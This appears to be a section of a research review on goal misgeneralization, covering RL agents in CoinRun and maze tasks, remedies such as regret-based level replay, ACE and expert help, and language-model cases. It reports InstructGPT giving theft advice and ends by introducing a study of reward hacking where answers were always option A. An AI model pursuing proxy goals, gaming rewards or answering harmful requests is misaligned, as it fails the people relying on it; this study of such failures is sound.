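They tested this with another 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to a red line (R² = 0.56). This supports the explanation but leaves much unexplained, as does a further experiment. They trained agents on a red line, which is visible in only one grid on a black background, and expected no misgeneralization. But when they tested those agents on a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each.

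For many of these agents, "go to whatever is bright in the green grid" may describe the learned goal better than "go to yellow things" or "go to lines". A designer listing possible proxies could easily miss that goal.

The random seed can also produce unusual agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random when both lines were visible in only one grid. A team would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one run out of 512. Even parts of the same trained system may learn different goals, since the actor and critic in CoinRun learned different proxies.

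### Simpler proxies and denser ones

Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy might be easier to learn than the intended goal because it uses simpler features or because it is *denser*, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. They compare this with evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but has produced humans who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Food is a simpler goal than fitness, and a person can get it several times a day.

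The best evidence for simplicity comes from image classification. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on simple drawings in which colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then mixed the features up to see which one the networks had used. All three network designs relied mainly on colour, and the ranking of features changed little over 10 random initializations. In two of the designs, accuracy was nearly 100% with colour as the correct answer, and at the chance level of one in three with any other feature. Without colour as a cue, the networks mostly used scale.

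Scimeca and colleagues explain this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of something. Many more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. Their estimates of each feature's complexity matched the order of preference well. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports a similar ranking when two features both predicted the label. Networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The less favoured feature was sometimes harder to recover from the trained network than from an untrained one.

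*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends this kind of argument to reinforcement learning. It models training as a trade-off between a policy's regret and its complexity, and predicts that agents will move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a gridworld experiment, regret fell in sudden steps as a measure of complexity rose. When the intended goal and the proxy are completely correlated in training, both can have zero regret, so complexity would decide which one is learned. However, the theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner, and real training may behave differently.

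How simple a goal is also depends on the network and its input. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, repeating the dish's grid made the dish a more attractive goal, although "go to the dish" was no simpler to state in words. Ease of learning doesn't always predict which features a network represents most strongly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, a 2024 paper, trained networks to report an object's colour, shape and texture. Residual networks, which have connections that skip over layers, represented shape much more strongly than colour, even though colour was the easiest for them to learn and shape the hardest.

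There is less evidence for density. Langosco and colleagues offer it as one possible reason the agent collects keys in keys and chests, since it picks up keys more readily than it opens chests. But they did not vary density separately from simplicity. Density can't explain the yellow-line result, because in training the agent reached "a yellow thing" and "a line" at the same moment.

### Agents with a training history

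What the agent learned earlier may also influence which goal it learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on one goal or on two in sequence, then tried to predict the agents' later preferences from that history.

Their agents searched 8-by-8 mazes for an object such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point and ended the episode, while every other step subtracted 0.1. The object could be black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, making 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals for another 3 million steps. This produced 96 two-stage agents, which joined the 12 original agents for a total of 108 in the main analysis.

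The goal was the only object in each of these mazes, so its colour and shape were completely correlated. Even an agent that learned to "go to any object" would have earned full reward.

To measure each agent's preferences, Brown and Young put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, some with a colour (green) or shape that had never appeared in a training goal, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs.

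Most agents behaved as if they had a stable ranking of the objects, although an agent that had only seen one object at a time could have chosen erratically between two. Brown and Young used the Elo system for rating chess players to give each object a score for each agent, and fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure covers all 298 agents in the study, including the ones trained with distractors, described below.

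Shape usually influenced the ranking more than colour, though this varied by shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The cross was the strongest feature overall, and black was the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black.

Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross valued crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The same pattern held on average across the two-stage agents. This makes sense because the second stage contained no counterexamples to the first goal. Its mazes had no blue diamonds, so the agent never lost reward by wanting one.

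An early goal could also keep the agent from learning part of a new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already find the new goal by its colour, so it had little to gain from learning the shape. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences significantly when the two goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong order effects when the goals had nothing in common.

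### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's prediction method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It has five steps:

1. Describe each object by a list of features, φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for everything else.
2. Give the simulated agent ten hidden numbers, *w*. The value of an object is *v* = φ · *Sw*, where *S* is a "saliency matrix" that determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another.
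3. Turn values into choices. With objects *a* and *b* in the maze, the chance of reaching *a* first is e^*v*a / (e^*v*a + e^*v*b + 1), where the 1 represents reaching neither.
4. Simulate training by repeatedly adjusting *w* to increase *P* + τ*h*(*P*). *P* is the chance of reaching the goal, and *h*(*P*) is a measure of randomness that is highest when *P* is one half. A larger τ makes the simulated agent less reliable. For a second stage, continue from the *w* that the first stage produced.
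5. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust *S*, τ and the starting value of *w* to reduce the error. These settings amount to 57 numbers, which are the same for every agent.

In a stage without distractors, step 4 settles when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the value settles at about 1.43, and the simulated agent reaches the goal about 81% of the time.

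The goal's features share the increase in value according to their strengths in *S*. With the fitted numbers, training on a red cross gives about 67% of the increase to the cross shape and 33% to red, while training on a red diamond gives 56% to red and 44% to the diamond shape. These splits match the difference between the two real agents.

The method also reproduces the effect of training on an earlier goal. If a simulated agent trains only on the red cross, the cross shape ends with a value of about 1.63. If it trains on the red diamond first, red already has a positive value when training on the red cross begins, so the red cross needs a smaller increase to reach 1.43, and the cross shape ends at only about 0.28.

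Brown and Young tested the method on training histories they had not used to fit it, and compared it with simpler versions. They computed the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones.

| Prediction method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 |
| No effects of one feature on another | 0.179 |
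| Using only the last stage | 0.207 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 |

Predictions based only on the last stage are clearly worse, so the earlier goal matters. Ignoring the order of the stages makes little difference on average, even though order had a large effect when goals shared a feature. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet fully capture order effects.

When they fitted the method to all the data, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. The figure was 79.03% when they rescaled the results to ignore episodes where the agent reached neither object. In a harder test, they fitted the method only to agents with one training stage and used it to predict the two-stage agents. The error rose to 0.185, which was still about half the error from giving every outcome an equal chance.

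The main weakness is that Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some of those agents might have had different preferences with another seed. The averages over many histories are therefore more reliable than the comparisons between individual agents.

### Distractors as counterexamples

Brown and Young trained another 190 agents with a *distractor* in at least one stage. The distractor was a second object that gave no reward, though each step towards it still carried a penalty of 0.1. A distractor can supply counterexamples, but its features determine which proxy they count against. If the goal is a red cross, a red ring is a counterexample to "go to red things". A blue ring is a counterexample to "go to any object", but it leaves red and cross completely correlated.

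The equations for latent policy gradients show how this should affect learning. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring. Let *P*d be the chance that the agent goes to the distractor and *P*0 the chance that it reaches neither object. Leaving aside the effects of one feature on another, each training step changes the values in these proportions:

- cross: *P*d + *P*0
- red: *P*0
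- ring: −*P*d

Early in training, the agent often reaches neither object, so learning to approach red objects helps. Once it nearly always reaches one of the two, *P*0 is close to zero and red stops gaining value. The cross keeps gaining value and the ring keeps losing it as long as the agent sometimes goes to the wrong object. A distractor that the agent never approaches has no effect.

The experimental support for this is indirect. Brown and Young fitted the method to the agents trained without distractors and used it to predict the preferences of those trained with them. It predicted these well, with an error of 0.154, compared with 0.366 for giving every outcome an equal chance. But none of the simpler versions left out the distractor's effect, so comparing them with the full method doesn't show how much that effect contributed. Brown and Young plot the preferences of each agent trained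 with distractors, but they leave these agents out of their analysis of general patterns and don't report how far a matching distractor shifted an agent from colour to shape on average.

### Why colour in one maze and shape in another?

Brown and Young say their result agrees with earlier work on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, matched new objects by shape or colour. The network matched them by shape 68% of the time on one set of images and 97% on another, although the strength of this bias varied greatly between random seeds. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) found that simple networks can develop a shape bias from fairly few categories and examples.

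But those networks may have learned to favour shape from their training labels. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) points out that ImageNet has many more categories based on shape than on colour. Hill and colleagues trained an agent to find objects named by single words in a simulated room. Some words were ambiguous, such as "dax", which always referred to a black pencil. They then asked for a "dax" and offered, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had also learned eight shape words and eight colour words tended to choose by colour. To get a notable shape bias, they had to teach an agent 20 shape words and no colour words.

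Training on other words can therefore determine what an ambiguous word means to the agent, much as an earlier goal did for Brown and Young's two-stage agents. Other training can't explain why their single-stage agents favoured shape, because those agents began with random weights and saw only one kind of object. Differences between the mazes, the images and the networks are a more likely explanation.

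| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze size | Up to 25 × 25 | 5 × 5 | 8 × 8 |
| Width of a square in the agent's image | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Network | Residual | Residual | Plain convolutional |
| Training goals | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | 12 objects |
| Main finding | Colour | Colour channel, varying with the seed | Usually shape |

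Image size probably matters in the original maze, where a visible object could be as small as one pixel, making its shape very hard to see. It doesn't explain the follow-up, where shapes were clearly visible.

The type of network doesn't explain the conflict in any obvious way either. In the 2024 experiments on learned representations, the residual networks favoured shape, but in the mazes the residual networks favoured colour and the plain one favoured shape. The 2024 experiments measured how strongly networks represented each feature after being trained to report all of them, which may not predict which feature an agent will follow when it needs only one.

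The choice of colours and shapes seems more important. A third of Brown and Young's training goals were black, the same colour as the walls, which made colour a poor guide and lowered its average influence. In their fitted model, red and blue are stronger than the diamond but weaker than the cross, plus or ring. If the goals had all been red or blue diamonds, the experiment might have found a preference for colour.

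The colour grids may also have had opposite effects in the two mazes. On Ramanauskas and Şimşek's black backgrounds, an agent relying on one grid could miss a line of the wrong colour, which would look like a preference for colour. Brown and Young's floor can't have been black, since the walls were. If it was white or grey, a red cross and a blue cross would both appear as the same dark cross in the green grid, so an agent relying on that grid would treat them alike and seem to prefer shape. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to repeat Brown and Young's experiment with a different floor colour.

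## Which remedies can work in each class?

If training contains even a few counterexamples, a training method can find and repeat them until the agent learns the intended goal. If it contains none, repeating the existing levels can't help, because the proxy earns full reward in all of them. A remedy then has to add new information, such as new kinds of level or help from someone who knows what the designers want.

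### Training for the worst case

Standard training maximizes average return, so rare counterexamples have little influence on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose judging a policy by its regret on the levels where it does worst. This objective is called *minimax expected regret*:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ, *R*)

G is the average regret of policy π under the intended goal, *R*, when levels come from the distribution Λ. An adversary chooses Λ to maximize this regret, and the aim of training is to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

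In some mazes, a mouse earns 0.995 by going straight to the cheese and nothing by waiting in the corner. If 0.1% of training levels are like this and the rest have the cheese in the corner, a mouse that always waits in the corner loses only about 0.001 on average. But the adversary can choose the rare mazes every time, which raises the mouse's regret to 0.995.

Theorem 2 concerns any policy π whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. Such a policy satisfies

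V(π; deployment, *R*) ≥ V\*(deployment, *R*) − ε.

The proof has three steps:

1. The adversary could have chosen the deployment levels, so π's regret in deployment is no higher than its worst-case regret.
2. The policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy plays every level perfectly and has no regret anywhere. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and π's is at most ε.
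3. Regret in deployment is the gap between π's return and the best possible return, so that gap is at most ε.

The share of counterexamples in training, α, doesn't appear in this bound because the adversary can choose rare levels with any frequency. It can also put all the weight on one level, so the bound holds for each level separately. A policy that meets the bound can't have the blind spots that some of the mice in the earlier experiments had.

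Step 2 fails if the agent can't tell which level it is in. Suppose in some mazes the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, and opening either door ends the episode. The mouse can only guess, so its regret is about 0.5. A mouse that also lost half the reward in ordinary mazes would have the same worst-case regret, so the objective would not reward it for improving there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound for such cases and point to a refinement of the objective that could address the problem.

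An adversary could instead choose the levels where the agent's return is lowest, but many of those levels are impossible. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels the adversary collected, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The resulting agents did poorly even on ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem, because regret is zero in a level where no agent could earn any reward.

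### Replaying and editing levels

In practice, the adversary can choose only from levels it has found or made. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that other researchers developed to make training more efficient and agents more capable.

*Robust prioritized level replay* keeps a collection of 4,096 levels and switches at random between two steps:

1. About two-thirds of the time, it draws a new batch of levels from the ordinary training distribution. The agent plays them without learning from them, and the method estimates its regret in each. Levels with high regret go into the collection and replace those with lower regret.
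2. About a third of the time, it draws levels from the collection, favouring those with high regret. The agent trains on them, and the method updates its estimates.

*ACCEL* also edits levels. After each round of training on stored levels, it copies them, makes 12 small random changes to each copy, and keeps the copies where regret is high. In the main maze experiments, these changes added or removed walls or moved the mouse's starting point, but never moved the cheese. A copy of a counterexample therefore usually remained a counterexample, so ACCEL could produce many counterexamples from one.

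Both methods usually trained on counterexamples much more often than the generator produced them. In Cheese in the Corner, all versions of both methods worked when 1% of levels were counterexamples, whereas standard training needed about 10%. The best version of ACCEL, which used exact regret values, worked well in all three grid worlds at every non-zero share of counterexamples tested, down to 0.001%. At that share, an ACCEL run in Cheese in the Corner would draw only about 16 counterexamples from the generator, so nearly all its training on counterexamples came from repeats and edited copies.

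The regret-based methods were also less sensitive to inductive bias. Extra copies of the dish's grid made standard training much less reliable but had little effect on the regret-based methods. Even when the counterexamples had cheese only near the corner, these methods sometimes produced agents that could find it anywhere in the maze.

These methods only approximate minimax regret. Most versions stopped working below some share of counterexamples, and some of the trained agents still had blind spots. The methods also took nearly twice as long to run as standard training, because the agent had to play extra levels so the method could estimate its regret.

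### When regret is hard to estimate

Calculating regret requires the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two approaches. The practical one estimates regret by subtracting the agent's current average return from the highest return it has ever achieved in that level. The other uses a search algorithm to calculate the best possible return exactly.

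The practical estimate of regret can miss the levels that matter most. If a mouse always goes to the corner and has never reached the cheese in a particular maze, its best and average returns there are both zero, so its estimated regret is zero too. Its true regret may be 0.995, but the method could discard the maze as if it were impossible. If the mouse happens to reach the cheese once, the estimate rises and the maze is likely to stay in the collection.

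This was a serious problem in Keys and Chests. The counterexamples had only 3 chests, so an agent that hoarded keys was unlikely to get a high return by luck. The practical estimate failed to pick out these levels, and ACCEL did worse than standard training. ACCEL also edits levels, which seems to have made matters worse because the poor estimates could skew its training levels more than they could with replay alone.

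ACCEL succeeded in the same game when it used exact regret. Calculating exact regret required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in each level. That is manageable on a small grid, but for many real tasks nobody can calculate the best possible result. The lowest thresholds therefore show what these methods could achieve with better estimates, not what developers can expect from them now. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a second agent could estimate the best return, or that training could use the critic's predictions.

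### When there is nothing to repeat

When α was zero, there were no counterexamples for replay to find. ACCEL couldn't create any in the main experiments either, because its edits never turned an ordinary level into one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested versions of ACCEL with different edits, shown here for Cheese in the Corner.

| Version of ACCEL | What the edits do to the cheese | Can they create counterexamples at α = 0? |
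|---|---|---|
| Identity (main experiments) | Leave it where it is | No |
| Constant | Move it to a random square with probability α, otherwise to the corner | No |
| Binomial | Make the same kind of move in about 65% of copies and leave it in the rest | No |
| Unrestricted | Always move it to a random square | Yes |

Only the unrestricted version could fill its collection with counterexamples when the generator produced none. It prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0, with either way of estimating regret.

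This version's edits put counterexamples into training, so it avoided the problem of complete correlation rather than solving it. The missing information came from whoever wrote an edit that could move the cheese. They had to make the cheese's position editable, but they didn't need to know that the mouse would otherwise learn to seek the corner. An editor that changed only the walls could have run indefinitely without creating a counterexample.

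Abdel Sadek and colleagues make two assumptions about such levels. The first is that developers can train agents in them, using a simulator or a learned model of the world. This is easy for a maze but harder for a robot or a scheduling assistant, where a simulation may leave out what changes in deployment.

The second assumption is that the reward is correct in these levels. A program that rewards the agent for touching cheese works wherever the cheese is. But designers usually check a reward in ordinary situations, and it may be wrong in unusual ones. If a mistake in the reward made a very high return possible in some odd level, a regret-based method would tend to select that level and train the agent to exploit the mistake.

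### Better feedback on the same levels

Knowing about the proxy doesn't help unless the agent meets situations where that knowledge affects its reward. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained agents in the original cheese maze, with the cheese in the upper right corner or in a larger region around it. They paused two-thirds of the way through each agent's training and gave samples of its behaviour to the language model GPT-4 Turbo. In 80% of queries, the model's output included the point that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

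The researchers then ran the agent in new mazes with the cheese at random positions, and asked GPT-4 to choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. They used its answers to train a *reward model*, a network that scores behaviour. This model penalized going to the upper right when the cheese was elsewhere. For the last third of training, the agent returned to its original mazes, and the reward model provided the rewards.

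This improved the agent's test performance for regions of size 2 to 7 and size 9, with the largest gain at size 4. It made no difference at size 1. The reward model could penalize a mouse for going to an empty corner, but at size 1 the cheese was always in the corner.

GPT-4 wasn't a very reliable judge. It scored 77% at identifying whether a path reached the cheese, where guessing would have scored 50%, and it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. A newer model would probably do better, but even a perfect judge couldn't have helped at size 1. Training the agent in the new mazes would have been a more direct solution. Nait El Barj and Sautory ruled this out to study cases where developers can't change the training environment or don't have a reward for the new one.

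### Learning from unlabelled test levels

Armstrong and colleagues tackled complete correlation in CoinRun by letting the agent see some test levels without their rewards. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), works as follows:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, and records which situations bring a reward.
2. It explores 50 test levels with the coin in random places, mostly moving right, and saves images from the first 50 steps of each. It receives no rewards.
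3. ACE compares these images with the earlier ones and produces two possible reward functions. In this experiment, one paid for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin.
4. A person looks at an image that scores highly under each reward function and picks the one that shows the intended goal.
5. The agent trains for 100,000 more steps on test levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

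The ACE agent then got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 new test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

A "prudent" version skips the person's choice and maximizes the average of the two reward functions. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels. This can work in CoinRun because an agent can go to the end of the level and then come back for the coin. It would work less well in Cheese on a Dish, where reaching either object ends the episode, so a prudent mouse would go to whichever was closer.

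Seeing the test levels changes the problem considerably. Langosco and colleagues tested their agents without any earlier exposure to the test environment, so the standard agent could not learn that the coin might be anywhere but the end of the level. The ACE agent saw levels where the coin was somewhere else. Those images alone don't show whether the coin or the end of the level matters, just as the unlabelled photographs in HappyFaces don't show whether to read the face or the word. A person chooses between them. Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE uses no new reward information in the new environment, but in the highest-scoring version the person's choice is information about the reward, even if it is only one bit.

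The last step also trains the agent on counterexamples, but with an inferred reward instead of the real one. ACE therefore shows that a small amount of unlabelled data and one human choice can largely replace rewarded counterexamples, not that an agent can learn the right goal under complete correlation alone. This could be useful because developers can often collect observations from a new setting before they have any reward for it. They would still have to notice that the setting had changed and be able to explore it safely while the agent was pursuing the wrong goal.

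Because ACE is proprietary, other researchers can't tell how it arrived at those two reward functions, or whether it would find the right ones when there are many plausible proxies. Armstrong and colleagues also don't report a score for an agent trained with real rewards on randomly placed coins, so we can't tell how many coins were missed because of the wrong goal and how many because of hazards such as monsters and lava. They mention a method related to ACE, DivDis, which trains one model to make several predictions and penalizes it when these are too closely related on unlabelled data.

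### Asking an expert

An agent that has learned the wrong goal could still do the right thing if it asked for help at the right time. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a standard CoinRun agent and an "expert" agent trained on randomly placed coins. Whenever the standard agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action. The paper compared rules for when to ask, each on 1,000 test levels.

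The first set of rules made the agent ask for help when it was uncertain what to do, according to one of five measures, such as whether the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold. With each measure, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked rarely, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent usually asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of the level.

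Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which learned what ordinary training levels looked like and triggered a request for expert help when something looked different. It did better with the agent's internal representation of the scene than with the raw image, where a coin takes up very few pixels. Even then, it did only about as well as random requests, which did significantly better than the uncertainty rules. The researchers suspect random requests worked well because they came throughout the level, so the expert could often guide the agent before it passed the coin.

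To find out whether better timing was possible, they trained separate policies on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. These did much better than any other rule, and better than the expert playing alone. The policy given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It tended to ask near ledges, where the training levels often had coins.

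Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. This fits complete correlation, because the agent could earn full reward in training without detecting the coin. It also fits the earlier finding that the coin's presence made no discernible difference to a CoinRun critic. But the evidence is indirect. The researchers used only the network's second-to-last layer, and the policy may have had little need to use a faint trace of the coin because asking near ledges worked well enough. They could have tested the claim more directly by training a simple classifier to detect the coin from each layer.

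If the conclusion is right, complete correlation in training also leaves an agent that has learned to ignore the coin unable to use its own measure of what is unusual to detect that the coin has moved. An agent trained with some counterexamples might do better, since representing the coin would have helped it during training, but the experiment didn't test one.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, a benchmark for how agents can learn when to ask an expert for help. The agent never interacts with the expert during training and then faces new conditions at test time. A CoinRun agent is in a similar situation, since it already gets every coin in training and so gains nothing by asking for help there.

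Other researchers have trained agents in situations where asking does help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), an agent earns 0.3 for a question about a known obstacle to its task and loses 0.1 for a question that is irrelevant or repeats one already resolved. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. Training improved both the agents' questions and their success at the tasks, and the skill carried over to another domain. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), Jiang, Paris and colleagues trained a robot's help-seeking policy on records of when past interventions had been useful and how well the robot was doing alone. In a user study, the policy made fewer unnecessary requests and gave novices better support.

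Neither of these methods was designed for goal misgeneralization, and they may not transfer to it easily. A stuck robot makes little progress, which is a useful sign that it needs help, but the CoinRun agent makes excellent progress until it reaches the wall. Learning when to ask also requires training situations where asking for help works better than continuing alone, so developers again need examples of the kind of failure they want to prevent.

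### Describing the task in words

Changing the agent's inductive bias could also help when training has no counterexamples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2023 master's thesis by Giulio Starace that explores doing this by giving the agent a description of its task in natural language. The instruction "get the coin" specifies one of the several goals that fit a reward for touching the coin at the end of a level.

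The instruction helps only if the agent already understands the words. Suppose an agent starts with no knowledge of language and trains only on levels with the coin at the end, always with the same instruction. It could earn full reward by treating "get the coin" as "go right", or by ignoring the instruction. The agents trained by Hill and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity with the word "dax", and how they interpreted it depended on which other words they had learned.

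Other tasks could provide the missing information. If the agent also learned to "get the gem" and "go to the wall" in levels where the gem and the wall were in different places, it would have to use the words to tell objects and locations apart. It might then interpret "coin" correctly in CoinRun, even though its CoinRun levels contained no counterexamples. A network pretrained on text could already have similar knowledge. In both cases, the agent's inductive bias could still lead it to ignore the words in favour of an easier cue.

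### Can designers foresee what to vary?

The main objection to adding diversity is that designers can't know in advance which kinds they will need. CoinRun already had varied layouts and obstacles, but Langosco and colleagues conclude that preventing the failure required "diversity of a different sort". In hindsight, the coin's position obviously should have varied. For a more complex system, designers would have to consider everything that stays the same throughout training, including things they have never thought of as changeable.

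Training may not have to match deployment exactly, since CoinRun agents trained with coins near the end of the level learned to collect them anywhere. But the mice kept preferring one part of the maze, which suggests this may not hold for every task.

Another reply is that designers can leave much of the search to the training method. They don't need to identify the proxy in advance, because a regret-based adversary searches for any level where the agent does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that this approach should improve as AI systems become more capable, because they will be better at finding or creating such levels. This is a good reason to let the adversary vary as many things as possible. But Theorem 2 covers only the levels available to the adversary. If all of them have the cheese in the corner, even a perfect adversary will never find a level that exposes a mouse that seeks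 the corner instead of the cheese.

Language models can suggest what to vary. One of GPT-4's answers to Nait El Barj and Sautory listed eight possible weaknesses in the maze training, including a fixed cheese location and the absence of "fake cheeses". Most had nothing to do with the corner, but testing a few unnecessary variations takes little effort in a maze. The 80% success rate may overstate GPT-4's foresight, though, because the cheese maze had already been published and could have been in its training data.

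Trinh and colleagues assume that designers will always miss something, so they think agents should recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help. Their results show that this is hard for an agent that has learned to ignore the relevant object. Asking for help at random avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything or on designers guessing the proxy. But it takes up the expert's time, and it works only if the expert knows the intended goal and steps in before the agent does something irreversible.

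## Do the language-model cases sort the same way?

The same test works for language models, but only for one stage of training at a time. A CoinRun agent starts with random weights and learns everything from its levels, so it is clear what its training contained. A language model is first pretrained to predict a huge amount of text, and later stages adjust its behaviour with examples or rewards. By the time it reaches a task where two goals always match, it has usually been trained on plenty of text in which they did not. Developers often don't publish their training data, so outsiders may be unable to check for counterexamples.

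### Evaluating expressions

In one case from Shah and colleagues, the "training" is just a prompt. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, ten worked examples of a computer evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each, the computer asks the user for the value of each variable and then gives the answer. All ten expressions have exactly two unknown variables.

The test expressions had between zero and three unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three correctly, but asked redundant questions when there were none. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It gave the right answer once the user replied "6", so the redundant question clearly didn't come from an inability to add.

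Each expression can count as a level. The intended goal is to compute the answer with as few questions as possible, and the proxy goal is to ask at least one question before answering. With two unknowns, the same dialogue is best for both goals. Only an expression with no unknowns could penalize the proxy goal, and the prompt didn't include one, so the examples contained no counterexample.

The examples also contained no counterexample to the goal "ask exactly two questions, then answer". Gopher didn't learn that goal, since it asked one question when there was one unknown and three when there were three. It is hard to say why Gopher avoided this mistake but still asked for the value of 6, because that makes no more sense than asking for a variable that isn't there.

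The case is unusual because of the written instruction above the examples. The instruction describes a computer that can evaluate expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", asks for the values of any unknown ones, and gives the result when it knows them all. Read literally, the instruction separates the two goals, because the computer has nothing to ask when an expression has no unknowns.

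The instruction is still not a counterexample, because none of the ten examples showed the right response to an expression without unknowns. But a careful reader of Gopher's prompt would have known from the instruction what to do with 6 + 2, whereas nobody could have used CoinRun's training data to tell its two goals apart. Gopher had the instruction but gave more weight to the pattern in the examples. Judged by its examples, the case belongs under complete correlation, with a note that the prompt also included the intended goal in words.

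Gopher dates from 2021. Developers now train most models to follow instructions, so newer models should give that sentence more weight. Replacing one of the ten examples with an expression that has no unknowns would test whether a single counterexample is enough.

### InstructGPT

Shah and colleagues call InstructGPT only a "possible example". OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human preferences to make InstructGPT, which was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. GPT-3 responded to the same prompt with a list of similar questions, so the fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to answer questions, including ones it should have declined.

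Shah and colleagues speculate that the fine-tuning included few harmful questions. On innocuous questions, "give an informative answer" would have earned as much reward as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". But labellers were told during training to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness, so they may have preferred the harmful answers. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings on harmful questions were noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not.

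The classification therefore depends on two things that outsiders don't know.

| Harmful questions in the fine-tuning | What labellers preferred | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Would have preferred a refusal | Complete correlation |
| Some | Refusal | Incomplete correlation |
| None or some | Harmful answer | Wrong reward, not goal misgeneralization |
| Some | Divided | Unclear |

The noisy case is awkward because disagreement among labellers weakens a counterexample. Suppose a reward model learns from labellers' choices between a refusal and a harmful answer, and a fraction *p* of them choose the refusal. Under the usual statistical model for such choices, the refusal's reward exceeds the harmful answer's by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This is about 2.2 if 90% choose the refusal, but only 0.4 if 60% do. At 50% the two rewards are equal, and below 50% the harmful answer's reward is higher.

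More training on these questions would help only if most labellers preferred refusals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' regret-based methods also depend on a correct reward in such cases, but the researchers suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain there and still encourage safe behaviour.

### When the answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) avoided these uncertainties by deliberately building the correlation into the training data. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, they turned school maths problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. In the biased training set, the correct answer was always option A. The control set used the same questions with the answers shuffled.

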